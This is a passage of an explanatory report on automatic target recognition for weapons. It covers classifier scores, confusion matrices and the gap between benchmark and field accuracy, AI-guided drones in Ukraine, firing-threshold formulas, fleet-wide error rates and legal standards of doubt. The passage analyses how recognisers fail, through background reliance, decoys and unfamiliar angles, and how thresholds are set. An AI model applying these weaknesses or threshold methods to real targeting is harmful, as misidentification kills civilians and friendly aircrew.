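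When the alarm sounds, the system should set the *L* for that source to 1, recalculate every identity that relied on it, and change any contact that no longer meets the standard for "hostile" back to "unknown". The warning has to reach both the person who can authorise fire and the technician who can repair the set, and it should stay on the display until someone has shown that the source works again.

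## How well machines recognise targets

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software tries to recognise a contact by its shape, heat or radar reflection, so it can be used when the contact does not answer an identification query. In published tests, recent software is often right more than 90 percent of the time on images like those in its training data, but one such network was right less than a quarter of the time when the scenery changed.

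### From an image to a score

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, splits the work into detection, which finds possible targets in a large image, and classification, which identifies them. Older software often compared each candidate with stored templates. Most current software uses a neural network, which developers train by showing it thousands of labelled images and adjusting its internal weights until its answers match the labels. Developers don't specify which features identify a tank, so the network can use anything in the images that happens to separate one label from another.

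For each candidate, a typical classifier calculates a raw score for every category in its training data. A standard formula then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 100 percent:

share of category *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

Here *s*ᵢ is the raw score of category *i*, and *n* is the number of categories. If the raw scores are 2 for a tank, 1 for a truck and 0 for a car, the shares are 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software reports the category with the largest share only if that share reaches a threshold. In this example it reports a tank if the threshold is 60 percent, but at 80 percent it reports nothing or refers the image to a person. A lower threshold finds more real targets but produces more false positives, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

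### One system, several accuracies

Suppose ATR software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are tanks. A confusion matrix counts its right and wrong answers:

| | Software reports a tank | Software reports something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 957 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 96 percent. Software that never reported a tank would score 95 percent, because only 50 of the vehicles are tanks. The software finds 45 of those 50, a recall of 90 percent, and wrongly reports 38 of the 950 other vehicles as tanks, a false-positive rate of 4 percent. Only 45 of its 83 tank reports are therefore correct, a precision of 54 percent. A seller could truthfully advertise 96 percent accuracy for a weapon that would attack nearly as many other vehicles as tanks.

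Precision and accuracy also depend on where the test takes place, because the proportion of tanks varies from place to place. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were tanks and the software had the same recall and false-positive rate, it would correctly identify 450 tanks and mistake 20 other vehicles for tanks. Its precision would rise to 96 percent, while its accuracy would fall to 93 percent.

The matrix leaves out rocks and sheds that the software mistakes for vehicles. Nobody can count all the places in a landscape where there is no vehicle, so developers usually quote these errors as false alarms per image or per square kilometre. Many published tests avoid the problem by giving the software small images that each contain one vehicle, so their scores don't measure false alarms from empty ground.

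Researchers often score detection tests by mean average precision (mAP), on a scale from 0 to 100. They lower the threshold step by step, average the precision over all levels of recall, and then average over the categories. A common version also averages over ten standards for how closely the software's box must match the object's true outline. A score of 80 therefore doesn't mean that 80 percent of reports are correct, and it doesn't describe the weapon's performance at any one threshold a commander might set.

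### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

For more than 25 years, the main test of ATR from radar images has been MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar images of ten military vehicles. This type of radar can image the ground in any weather, day or night. Networks now score about 99 percent on MSTAR. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a modern network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differs enough for a network to identify the vehicle from it. Researchers had warned about this in 2004, but MSTAR remained the standard test.

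A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, was meant to be harder and covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained a network on images from the two simplest, sandstone and bare soil. The network was 97 percent accurate on new images of the same terrain, but 23 percent accurate on images from a factory site, a city and woodland. When Shaya trained and tested it with the background blanked out, its accuracy in the new places rose to 31 percent, so the background had been causing some of its errors. Other networks scored between 13 and 34 percent on the same test.

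Training on more radar data did not stop networks from relying on the background. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a network that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored four to six points higher than the first network on both datasets, though the two were equally accurate on full images. A buyer who compared only the full-image scores would not have noticed that SARATR-X relied more on the background.

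Accuracy also fell when the radar's downward angle differed from those in the training data. It averaged 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. The networks were trained on only 230 images of each vehicle type, so a larger training set might improve accuracy.

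Changes to the sensor can be easier to handle. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that two networks still performed very well when the radar band or polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) changed. It reports no good method for handling a change of scene or angle.

Camouflage causes a similar loss in ordinary photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on seven types, including the Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks. Its score fell from 86.6 mAP on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The photographs were mostly close-ups in which a person could easily see a vehicle, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

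The team recovered part of the loss by adding foliage and netting to the training pictures with an image generator. This raised the score to 69.9 without making the detector worse on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even drawing black bars across the training pictures raised it to 62.6. But on multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that the image generator reproduced badly, the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9. Although that drop is small enough to be chance, it is a reason to test each kind of camouflage separately.

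A fall in a score can also mean that the new test is harder. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find vehicles in thermal images taken from drones. It scored 63.3 mAP on familiar datasets, and 50.8 and 25.6 on two new ones. A detector that had also trained on thermal images from the new datasets reached only 67.5 and 52.3. Unfamiliarity therefore reduced the score by about 17 points on the first and 27 on the second, where the drones flew much lower. The team made artificial thermal images from ordinary photographs of the new places and combined them with grey-scale copies of the photographs. This recovered 60 to 70 percent of the loss, so a force that can photograph an area in advance can prepare its software better.

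Thermal sensors also have difficulty detecting an object that is as warm as its background. This effect, known as thermal crossover, depends on the weather and the time of day. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that one small detector missed 70 percent of drones marked "TC", which probably stands for thermal crossover, compared with 31 percent under other conditions.

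### Unknown objects, overconfident scores and decoys

A classifier whose only categories are tank, truck and car cannot label a combine harvester correctly. Suppose the harvester resembles none of them and gets raw scores of −8, −9 and −10. The formula still gives a tank 67 percent, as it did for raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, because it uses only the differences between scores. Developers can add an "other" category or reject objects whose raw scores are all low. Both help, but an "other" category is limited by the examples used to train it, and an unfamiliar object can still get a high score by accident.

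A gap in the training data can produce the same kind of error with a known vehicle. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten types at only one, then tested it at the angle missing for those ten. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised the ten types 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle. It had apparently learned to classify any vehicle seen from that angle as one of the 30 types, and it did so with 90 percent of the images of the other ten. It was 69 percent accurate on the 30 types, so a test on those alone could have made it look fairly competent.

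Because the angle of each image is known, Shaya suggests that the system look up the nearest angle in its library for every candidate type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This simple precaution doesn't require a better network or depend on the network detecting its own mistakes.

Shaya calls the wrong answers "confident" but does not report the network's scores. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 190 of 200 detections scored at 95 percent are correct. Developers can adjust the scores to achieve this on a set of test images, but the scores may then be too high on new terrain. If only 120 of 200 detections scored at 95 percent were correct there, a threshold of 95 percent would let through two mistakes in every five reports instead of one in 20.

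There is good evidence that this kind of failure is common in image recognition. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that networks' confidence scores became less reliable as images moved further from the training data, even after developers had calibrated the scores on familiar images. Scores do sometimes fall when accuracy does, so a 2026 policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, goes too far in predicting as a general rule that a targeting algorithm in an unfamiliar environment will give wrong answers confidently. The size of the problem for military vehicles is unclear, because neither Shaya nor the teams that ran the camouflage and thermal tests compared scores with results. A buyer should ask for that comparison for each kind of terrain and sensor.

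An enemy can also cause misidentification on purpose. Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. People chose those targets, so software could do better without being perfect. Software that looked only at a vehicle's shape might be easier to fool than a person, who could notice that the launcher never moved. A system that compared the shape with the vehicle's heat and radar reflection would be harder to fool with a wooden copy. The tests by Shaya, Stein and Eker did not include decoys, so a high score on them would not be evidence that the software could tell a decoy from a real target.

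### Drones that lose their operators

The war in Ukraine is the largest trial of ATR in service. Jamming there often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. In the most common arrangement, the pilot finds a target on video and marks it, and software then follows the marked object and steers the drone into it. The software can do this even if the link fails, but the pilot can then no longer correct a mistake or call off the attack. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of such guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing ones.

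Following an object is much easier than recognising one. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the think tank CSIS, reports that AI in Ukraine handles separate functions such as recognition, tracking and the last stretch of navigation, but typically does not find, select and attack targets on its own. Some drones do more in the final approach. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry describes onboard software that analyses live video to identify military equipment.

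The published success rates are high, but they do not measure recognition. Breaking Defense cites a think-tank estimate that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from one brigade in which a vision module costing about $70, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, raised hit rates from 20 to 80 percent. This figure is best treated as a developer's claim. Both sources count a hit when the drone reaches what the pilot or the software aimed at, even if that was a friendly truck.

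Pilots' accounts have the same gap. One pilot told Reuters that without AI guidance he could not have hit a target about 20 kilometres away. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* describes the target as "what appeared to be a Russian tank". Another pilot, quoted by Euromaidan Press, called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" that performs badly when a vehicle is driving over rough ground. Earlier systems sometimes lost the target altogether. Footage from January 2024, described by the Institute for the Study of War (2025), shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking on to an armoured vehicle and then veering away at the last minute.

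The best-known case in which software may have chosen the target is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small winged drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia computer with readable object-recognition software, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). The investigators believe that Russia lets AI choose the final target. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) calls the targeting system experimental.

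This is weak evidence about how accurate the software was. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says the drone was heading for the petrol station when it crashed into a wall. If so, the software may have recognised the target its developers intended but failed to steer the drone to it. The deaths could have resulted from the choice of target, a flying error or both. The many outlets that carried the story drew on the same *New York Times* report, which relied heavily on Ukrainian officials and people who had examined the wreckage.

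Such weapons may become more common. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets themselves. Developers on the other side also have more data. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) describes a plan by the company Enabled Intelligence to train targeting models on drone footage from the war. Training on footage from real battlefields should reduce the problem of unfamiliar terrain, at least while the fighting stays in similar terrain. But video of a strike often does not show whose vehicle was hit, and a model trained on a mistaken label will repeat the mistake.

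### From a vehicle type to a lawful target

Even perfect recognition of a vehicle's type may give little information about its side. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank. For a correct "T-72" label, the ratio *L* used in combining evidence is the share of enemy vehicles that are T-72s divided by the share of friendly vehicles that are. If T-72s make up 30 percent of the vehicles on each side, *L* is 1 and the label gives no information about the vehicle's side. If they make up 30 percent of the enemy's vehicles and 10 percent of friendly ones, *L* is 3. If the two sides have equal numbers of vehicles, one in four correctly labelled T-72s would then be friendly.

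The published tests do not measure this last step. Shaya, like Stein and colleagues, uses labels for types of vehicle, and Eker and colleagues use a single label, "vehicle". Software could learn to read painted markings, but mud can hide them and an enemy can copy them, so the software would usually need evidence from outside the image. That evidence, such as a reported position or a coded reply, has its own weaknesses.

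Recognising a person is easier than deciding whether it is lawful to attack them. The law of war protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it protects medics and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Whether someone is protected often depends on what they are doing or intend to do. Carrying a rifle does not prove that a person is a lawful target, since a civilian may carry one for protection and a surrendering soldier may not yet have put his down. Software can look for raised hands or a red cross, but if it misses such a sign in smoke or poor light, the person still matches its target category.

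When the American company Vals AI tested 14 general-purpose AI models on simulated battlefield images, some marked civilians, medics and surrendering soldiers as targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). Dedicated targeting software might do better or worse.

Buildings and vehicles raise the same problem, because their legal status can depend on how people use them. A petrol station may be a lawful target in some circumstances if it supplies an army, but not if it serves only local drivers, and an image classifier would give it the same label in both cases.

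### What has changed since Patriot and Aegis

Patriot sorted aircraft from missiles largely by how they flew, using criteria that people had written. A trained network can use far more detail. It can often tell dozens of vehicle types apart under familiar conditions, and developers can improve it by adding examples even where they could not write a rule. Cameras can also be used to check radar. In 2003, a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18 because radar data showed a missile that did not exist. A camera pointed at the missile's supposed position would have shown nothing there.

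Written rules have the advantage that people can read them and predict how a system will behave. Anyone who read the Aegis rule with the 1,150-knot minimum could tell that it would not apply to an airliner. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the failures of such systems could at least be traced afterwards, whereas a trained network's rules are hidden in its weights. This difference is real, though Shaya's blanked-out images show that testers can discover part of what a network relies on. Readable rules also did not save the Tornado, because developers had not fully corrected a known fault.

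The Tornado's misclassification also resembles the errors of trained networks. Patriot's software classified a jet as an anti-radiation missile, much as Shaya's network classified vehicles it had not been trained on from a given angle as ones it had. Both systems gave a definite answer about an object that their developers had not prepared them for. The Patriot crew then treated the answer as evidence of hostility, as an operator might when a screen labels a vehicle "T-72".

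Nobody knows whether today's recognisers make fewer mistakes in combat than Patriot did, because Patriot's error rate per friendly aircraft is unknown and the drone figures from Ukraine measure hits rather than correct identifications. However, the effects of correcting an error have become harder to predict. An engineer who narrows a written rule can work out which tracks the change will affect, but retraining a network to stop one mistake may also change how it classifies unrelated images, so developers have to test the whole system again.

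## Deciding how many false positives to tolerate

Whoever sets a recogniser's threshold has to decide how many false positives to accept in exchange for fewer false negatives. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on how many of the objects in view are hostile.

### The firing rule

Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, *F* the harm from shooting it if it is not, and *M* the harm from sparing it if it is. On average, firing does (1 − *p*) × *F* of harm and holding fire does *p* × *M*. Firing is the less harmful choice when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

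*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives a general version of this rule for any classifier whose two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If they are equal, the rule is to fire when the object is at least 50 percent likely to be hostile. If sparing a hostile object is far worse than hitting an innocent one, the rule calls for firing at something that is probably innocent, just as a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine.

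The table applies the rule to some invented cases, with harm measured in expected deaths.

| Situation | *F* | *M* | Fire only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible chemical missile heading for a crowded base; otherwise a friendly two-seat jet | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| The same, but the missile could carry only an ordinary warhead | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Lone unidentified aircraft, far from any target; otherwise a friendly two-seat jet | 2 | 0.1 | 95% |
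| The same, but otherwise an airliner with 150 people aboard | 150 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

The first row assumes a one-in-ten chance that the missile carries a chemical warhead, and 2,000 deaths if it does. Coalition planners worried about chemical warheads in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board, this was one reason they wanted Patriot to intercept missiles at high altitude. American inspectors later found no stockpile of chemical weapons in Iraq. An intelligence estimate made far from the battery can therefore move the right threshold from 1 percent to 50 percent without any change in what the crew sees.

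For the lone aircraft, *M* is small because the crew can query it again or send a fighter to look. The table assumes that holding fire gives the aircraft one chance in 100 of killing ten people. As the aircraft gets closer, the crew has fewer chances to stop it, so *M* rises and the threshold falls. Captain Rogers reasoned this way when he held fire at 20 miles and launched at 10.

No single tolerance would work for both missions. A weapon set to fire whenever a target was at least 1 percent likely to be hostile would shoot at almost any aircraft whose identity was in doubt. If the threshold were 95 percent, the weapon would not fire at an object that was 90 percent likely to be a chemical missile.

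The simple rule also assumes that a shot always stops its target and uses up nothing of value. Congressional investigators credited Patriot with only four Scuds out of 47 in 1991. At that rate, firing would save about 17 of the 200 lives in the first row, and the threshold would rise to about 11 percent. The threshold also rises when interceptors are scarce. If using one does harm *K*, because a later missile may then get through, the threshold becomes (*F* + *K*) / (*F* + *M*). Elkan warns that people often get such calculations wrong by measuring different outcomes from different baselines. For example, an interceptor is used up whether or not its target was hostile, so a planner who counts its loss only against mistaken shots will set the wrong threshold.

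### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The rule needs a value for *p*, which depends heavily on the base rate. The Defense Science Board counted nine hostile missiles and some 41,000 coalition sorties in about 30 days of war in 2003, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. Patriot crews wrongly shot down two aircraft, one for every 20,500 sorties. Those two mistakes were 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American crews, a rate that Hawley called unacceptable. The rate per sortie is closer to the risk a pilot took on each flight, and the rate per engagement is the chance that a given engagement was a mistake.

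Suppose a buyer wants no more than one wrong engagement in 100, with all nine missiles still engaged. The nine correct engagements must then make up at least 99 percent of the total, so the total can be at most 9 / 0.99, or 9.09, which allows 0.09 wrong engagements. Over 41,000 sorties, that is about one error per 450,000 sorties, or one friendly aircraft shot down in every 11 wars of the same size. This rate is 22 times better than the 2003 record.

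| Wrong engagements, as a share of all engagements | Wrong engagements alongside nine correct ones | Sorties per wrong engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (the 2003 record) | 2 | 20,500 |
| 10% | 1 | 41,000 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 87,000 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 450,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 4,550,000 |

These requirements would be much looser in a war with more missiles. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) reports more than 10,200 sorties in 38 days of fighting with Iran, and over 1,000 drones and 700 ballistic missiles intercepted, or about six sorties per threat. At the 2003 error rate per sortie, a force would have expected 0.5 mistaken shootdowns in those 38 days, or 0.03 percent of its engagements. Kuwaiti forces actually shot down three F-15Es, or one aircraft per 3,400 sorties. That is six times the 2003 rate but less than 0.2 percent of the 1,700 interceptions.

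The 2026 figures are rough. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, over a week before the 38 days ended. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* attributes the roughly 1,700 interceptions to American and allied forces together. Gulf News' *Iran's barrage was supposed to wreak havoc in Mideast* gives an early tally for Kuwait alone of 178 ballistic missiles and 283 drones, and three jets would be about 0.6 percent of that total. On any of these counts, the share of wrong engagements looks far lower than in 2003, although the error rate per flight was probably higher.

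The base rate also changes what a recogniser's score means. Suppose software trained on equal numbers of hostile and friendly objects gives a well-calibrated score of 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. Elkan shows how to correct the score for a new base rate, here by multiplying the odds by the new ratio of hostile to friendly objects. With nine hostile objects to 41,000 friendly ones, the corrected probability is 0.4 percent, below even the 1 percent threshold for a possible chemical missile. The correction assumes that each kind of object looks the same as it did in training, an assumption that failed badly in Shaya's tests on new terrain.

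The firing rule would have justified much of what happened in 2003. Nine of the 11 objects that American Patriot crews engaged were missiles, so the crews were right 82 percent of the time when they fired. If a chemical warhead was possible and the threshold was 1 percent, always firing in those cases would have done less expected harm than never firing. But the 82 percent combines two labels. Crews acted on the label "ballistic missile" ten times and were right nine times. They acted on "anti-radiation missile" once, against the Tornado, and were wrong. An anti-radiation missile also threatens mainly the radar and the people near it, so *M* was smaller. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it is a good reason to set a separate tolerance for each label.

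The rule also compares only firing and holding fire at one moment, and leaves out whether somebody could easily have removed the doubt beforehand, for example by loading the missing IFF code or narrowing the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. A crew can use the rule to decide whether to fire on a track, but a buyer also needs a standard for how often the system may be wrong.

### What to count

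Sorties are a poor unit for an error rate, although they are convenient because air forces record them. The Defense Science Board estimated that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each sortie produced 100 observations, the two mistakes of 2003 would amount to one per two million observations, and the target of one wrong engagement in 100 would become one error per 45 million observations. The system would be no safer, and a supplier could halve its quoted rate of errors per observation by making the radar observe twice as often.

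Repeated observations of one aircraft are not independent, so 100 correct results for the same jet give little more information than one.

Sorties have the opposite problem, because many of them carried no risk. Some aircraft never came within range of a Patriot, and after the second shootdown, on 2 April, batteries needed approval to fire. If half the sorties came after that, the error rate while crews were free to fire was nearer one per 10,000 sorties. Two mistakes is also such a small sample that the same system could easily have made none or four in an identical war.

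It is better to count false positives per hour that a non-hostile aircraft spends within range of a weapon that is free to fire. The buyer should ask for separate figures for the force's own jets, allied jets and airliners, because a system that is safe for aircraft with the right codes may still endanger those without them. It may also be hard to prove a very low rate in a trial.

### More weapons running the same software

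The expected number of wrong engagements is the error rate per hour multiplied by the number of weapons and the hours each is switched on. Suppose a weapon makes one wrong engagement per 100,000 hours. Sixty of them running day and night for 30 days accumulate 43,200 hours, so the expected number of wrong engagements is 0.43. If the errors are independent, there is a 35 percent chance of at least one. With 5,000 weapons, the expected number over the same month is 36. To keep it at 0.43, developers would have to cut each weapon's error rate by a factor of 83.

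A tolerance that seems strict for a few expensive batteries may therefore be far too loose for thousands of cheap drones, so a requirement should state the fleet size and hours of use it assumes. Long campaigns also add hours. The F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026 went down more than nine months into the war with Iran. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that an American official, speaking anonymously, confirmed that American forces had fired on it.

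The expected number of errors can be the same whether they come one at a time or all at once. If 1,000 weapons each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrong engagement on any day, the fleet averages one a day. If the errors are independent, a day with ten or more would occur about once in 25,000 years. But if all the weapons share one software fault, and a new jamming signal triggers it across the whole theatre on one day in 1,000, the fleet makes 1,000 wrong engagements that day and none on the other 999. The average is still one a day, but the force could lose most of its aircraft before anyone understood the problem.

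Real weapons would fall between these extremes, because they would meet different objects in different places. People can also make the same mistakes if they learn from the same course and look at the same display, and the Patriot batteries of 2003 shared training as well as software. But a crew that hears about a mistake on the radio can become more careful within minutes, whereas identical software will repeat the mistake until someone changes it or turns it off.

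Buying software from several suppliers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain, because some cases were hard for everyone. A force can also install updates on a few weapons first, or automatically return every weapon with the same software to manual control after one wrong engagement. The second measure would limit the damage, but it could leave a base undefended during an attack.

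### Standards for an acceptable error rate

The most natural comparison is with human crews. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) presents the case for it made by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Society accepts some risk from medicines and bridges because they do more good than harm, but an autonomous weapon mostly benefits the force that uses it, which saves money and protects its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller argue that civilians near the fighting should not bear extra risk for those benefits, so the weapon must endanger them no more than human soldiers would.

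This standard saves lives whenever a machine does better than human crews. If an automatic system would shoot down one airliner where human crews would shoot down three, rejecting it for being imperfect would lead to the deaths of two more planeloads of people. CNA suggests that if autonomous weapons prove safer for civilians, the legal duty to take precautions could require a state to use them.

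Deciding which humans to compare autonomous weapons with is difficult. CNA reports that in Afghanistan, strikes by remotely piloted drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft during the period studied. People chose the targets in both cases. CNA attributes the difference to the drones' complicated command structure and poor information sharing. A developer who chose the drone record as the baseline would have a much easier test to pass. The record of the Patriot crews of 2003 would also be a low standard. And if autonomous weapons are cheap enough to make attacks more frequent, they could kill more civilians in total even with a lower error rate.

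The comparison should also count everyone wrongly hit, whoever was at fault. CNA describes an early study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although investigators never found them at fault. If fault were judged in a similar way for weapons, a weapon could shoot down every friendly jet whose transponder had failed and still not be found at fault.

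A fixed ceiling on false positives does not depend on how often humans make mistakes. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) describes how President Obama in 2013 required "near certainty" that drone strikes outside declared war zones would cause no civilian casualties. According to Lewis, the philosopher Robert Sparrow would set the ceiling for autonomous weapons at zero because people can expect soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis replies that soldiers do kill civilians by mistake. A ceiling is attractive because a government can announce it in advance, and because nobody can use a poor human record to excuse exceeding it.

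A limit of zero wrong engagements is certain to hold only if the weapon never fires, and any other limit suits some wars better than others. Meeting a limit of one wrong engagement in 100 would have required a 22-fold reduction in the error rate in 2003, whereas the forces fighting Iran in 2026 met it comfortably and still lost three jets. A standard of "near certainty" avoids this problem because it sets no number, but officials can disagree about whether they have met it.

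A ceiling on false positives also does little good if the force cannot detect its own mistakes. According to Just Security, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq from 2016 and 2017 and found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Undercounting also weakens a comparison with human crews, but there it makes the human record look too good, so the test becomes harder for the machine.

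The last standard is to make the risk as low as feasible. CNA reports that Simpson and Müller also hold this view, so they treat the human comparison as a minimum, not a target. The best evidence for this standard comes from Afghanistan, where the international force changed its planning and training from 2009. For example, it watched an area long enough to learn what normal civilian activity looked like. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or increase in the force's own casualties. A force that only had to match its earlier record would have had no reason to look for those improvements.

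The objection to this standard is that "feasible" is vague and the organisation under scrutiny usually decides what it means. Before 2003, for example, the Pentagon left known faults in IFF unfixed. A dangerous weapon might also meet the standard because nobody knows how to make it safer. Buyers could reduce the first problem by requiring developers to list every safety measure they rejected, with its cost and expected benefit, and letting outsiders review the list.

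It makes sense for a buyer to combine these standards, rejecting any weapon that is more dangerous than well-trained crews doing the same job and withdrawing any that exceeds the ceiling set for its mission. Neither test gives developers a reason to stop improving a weapon that passes, so the duty to reduce risk should continue while the weapon is in service.

### Why civilian harm has no simple price

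Under the firing rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh a civilian death. Engineers can protect civilians by raising *F*. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), for instance, allows for "a very high cost" when someone classifies a civilian as a legitimate target. But for any finite *F*, a large enough *M* brings the threshold back down. An infinite *F* sets the threshold at 100 percent, so the weapon can never fire while any doubt remains. No value of *F* expresses the principle that civilians are not lawful targets, however useful attacking them would be.

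The law of war deals with this by imposing separate duties. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and call off an attack if the target proves not to be military. They must also refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This weighing applies to civilians who may die in an attack on a military target, and does not make the civilians themselves a target.

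The Protocol also says that attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. A similar presumption covers places normally used by civilians, such as homes and schools. These rules mainly protect people and property on land. For fighting at sea and in the air, the Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses, and other rules of war protect airliners.

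States read the rule on doubt differently. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule applies only when substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

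None of these texts gives a percentage. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) writes that leading states and scholars have filled the gap with a "Balancing Approach", in which the certainty required varies with the military and humanitarian stakes. This approach is close to the firing rule. In a seminar with Mohamad Al-Hakim (2012), Haque objected that it ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die. He proposed a minimum level of certainty that soldiers must reach before using deadly force, whatever the stakes. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) accepts a minimum but would set it at the preponderance of the evidence, meaning the target is more likely than not to be a combatant.

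Some lawyers doubt that a fixed threshold can work. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that such a threshold does not reflect how armed forces choose targets. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* concludes that the minimum required by law varies with conditions on the ground. It also separates two questions that the firing rule combines: whether the target is military, and whether the harm to nearby civilians would be excessive.

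Requiring a fixed minimum probability that a target is hostile can lead to many deaths. Suppose an object has a 40 percent chance of being a missile that would kill 200 people and a 60 percent chance of being a light aircraft with two civilians aboard. On average, firing would kill 1.2 innocent people and holding fire would lead to 80 deaths, yet a minimum of 50 percent would forbid the shot. Few commanders would accept that result, and the British reading of the rule on doubt seems to allow them some discretion when their own troops are in danger. But a minimum of 1 percent could let a weapon fire at 99 light aircraft for every missile.

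The minimum matters less when a target that isn't hostile could only be a friendly military jet, because the rule on doubt protects civilians. A government may decide how much risk its own aircrew should run in return for protection from missiles. When the battery and the aircrew belong to different countries, as with the American battery and the British Tornado crew, the aircrew's government may not agree to the same risk.

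A programmer can respect these differences by keeping the tests separate. The weapon should fire at an object that might be civilian only if *p* exceeds both the legal minimum and *F* / (*F* + *M*), and no value of *M* should lower the minimum. The duty to verify also means that, if there is time, the weapon should send another query or use a different sensor and wait for the result before firing. Lawyers and commanders would have to set the minimum for each mission, because a programmer has neither the authority nor the information to do so.

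Some of the most effective precautions come before anyone has a track to judge. A battery crew expecting ballistic missiles can use a low threshold for firing with much less danger to civilians if the government has first closed the airspace to civilian flights. Iran had not done so before its forces shot down Flight 752.

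## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

The error rate in a requirement usually describes the machine alone. Most forces also count on a person to stop some of its wrong engagements, so the risk to a pilot depends on how many mistakes get past both. That is the number of machine errors multiplied by the share the supervisor misses. Psychologists have tried to measure this share for more than 30 years, mostly with students and simulated tasks, and in several experiments people missed more than half of the machine's errors.

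Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator who approves a launch at a friendly jet that the system has labelled hostile makes an error of commission.

### Following wrong advice

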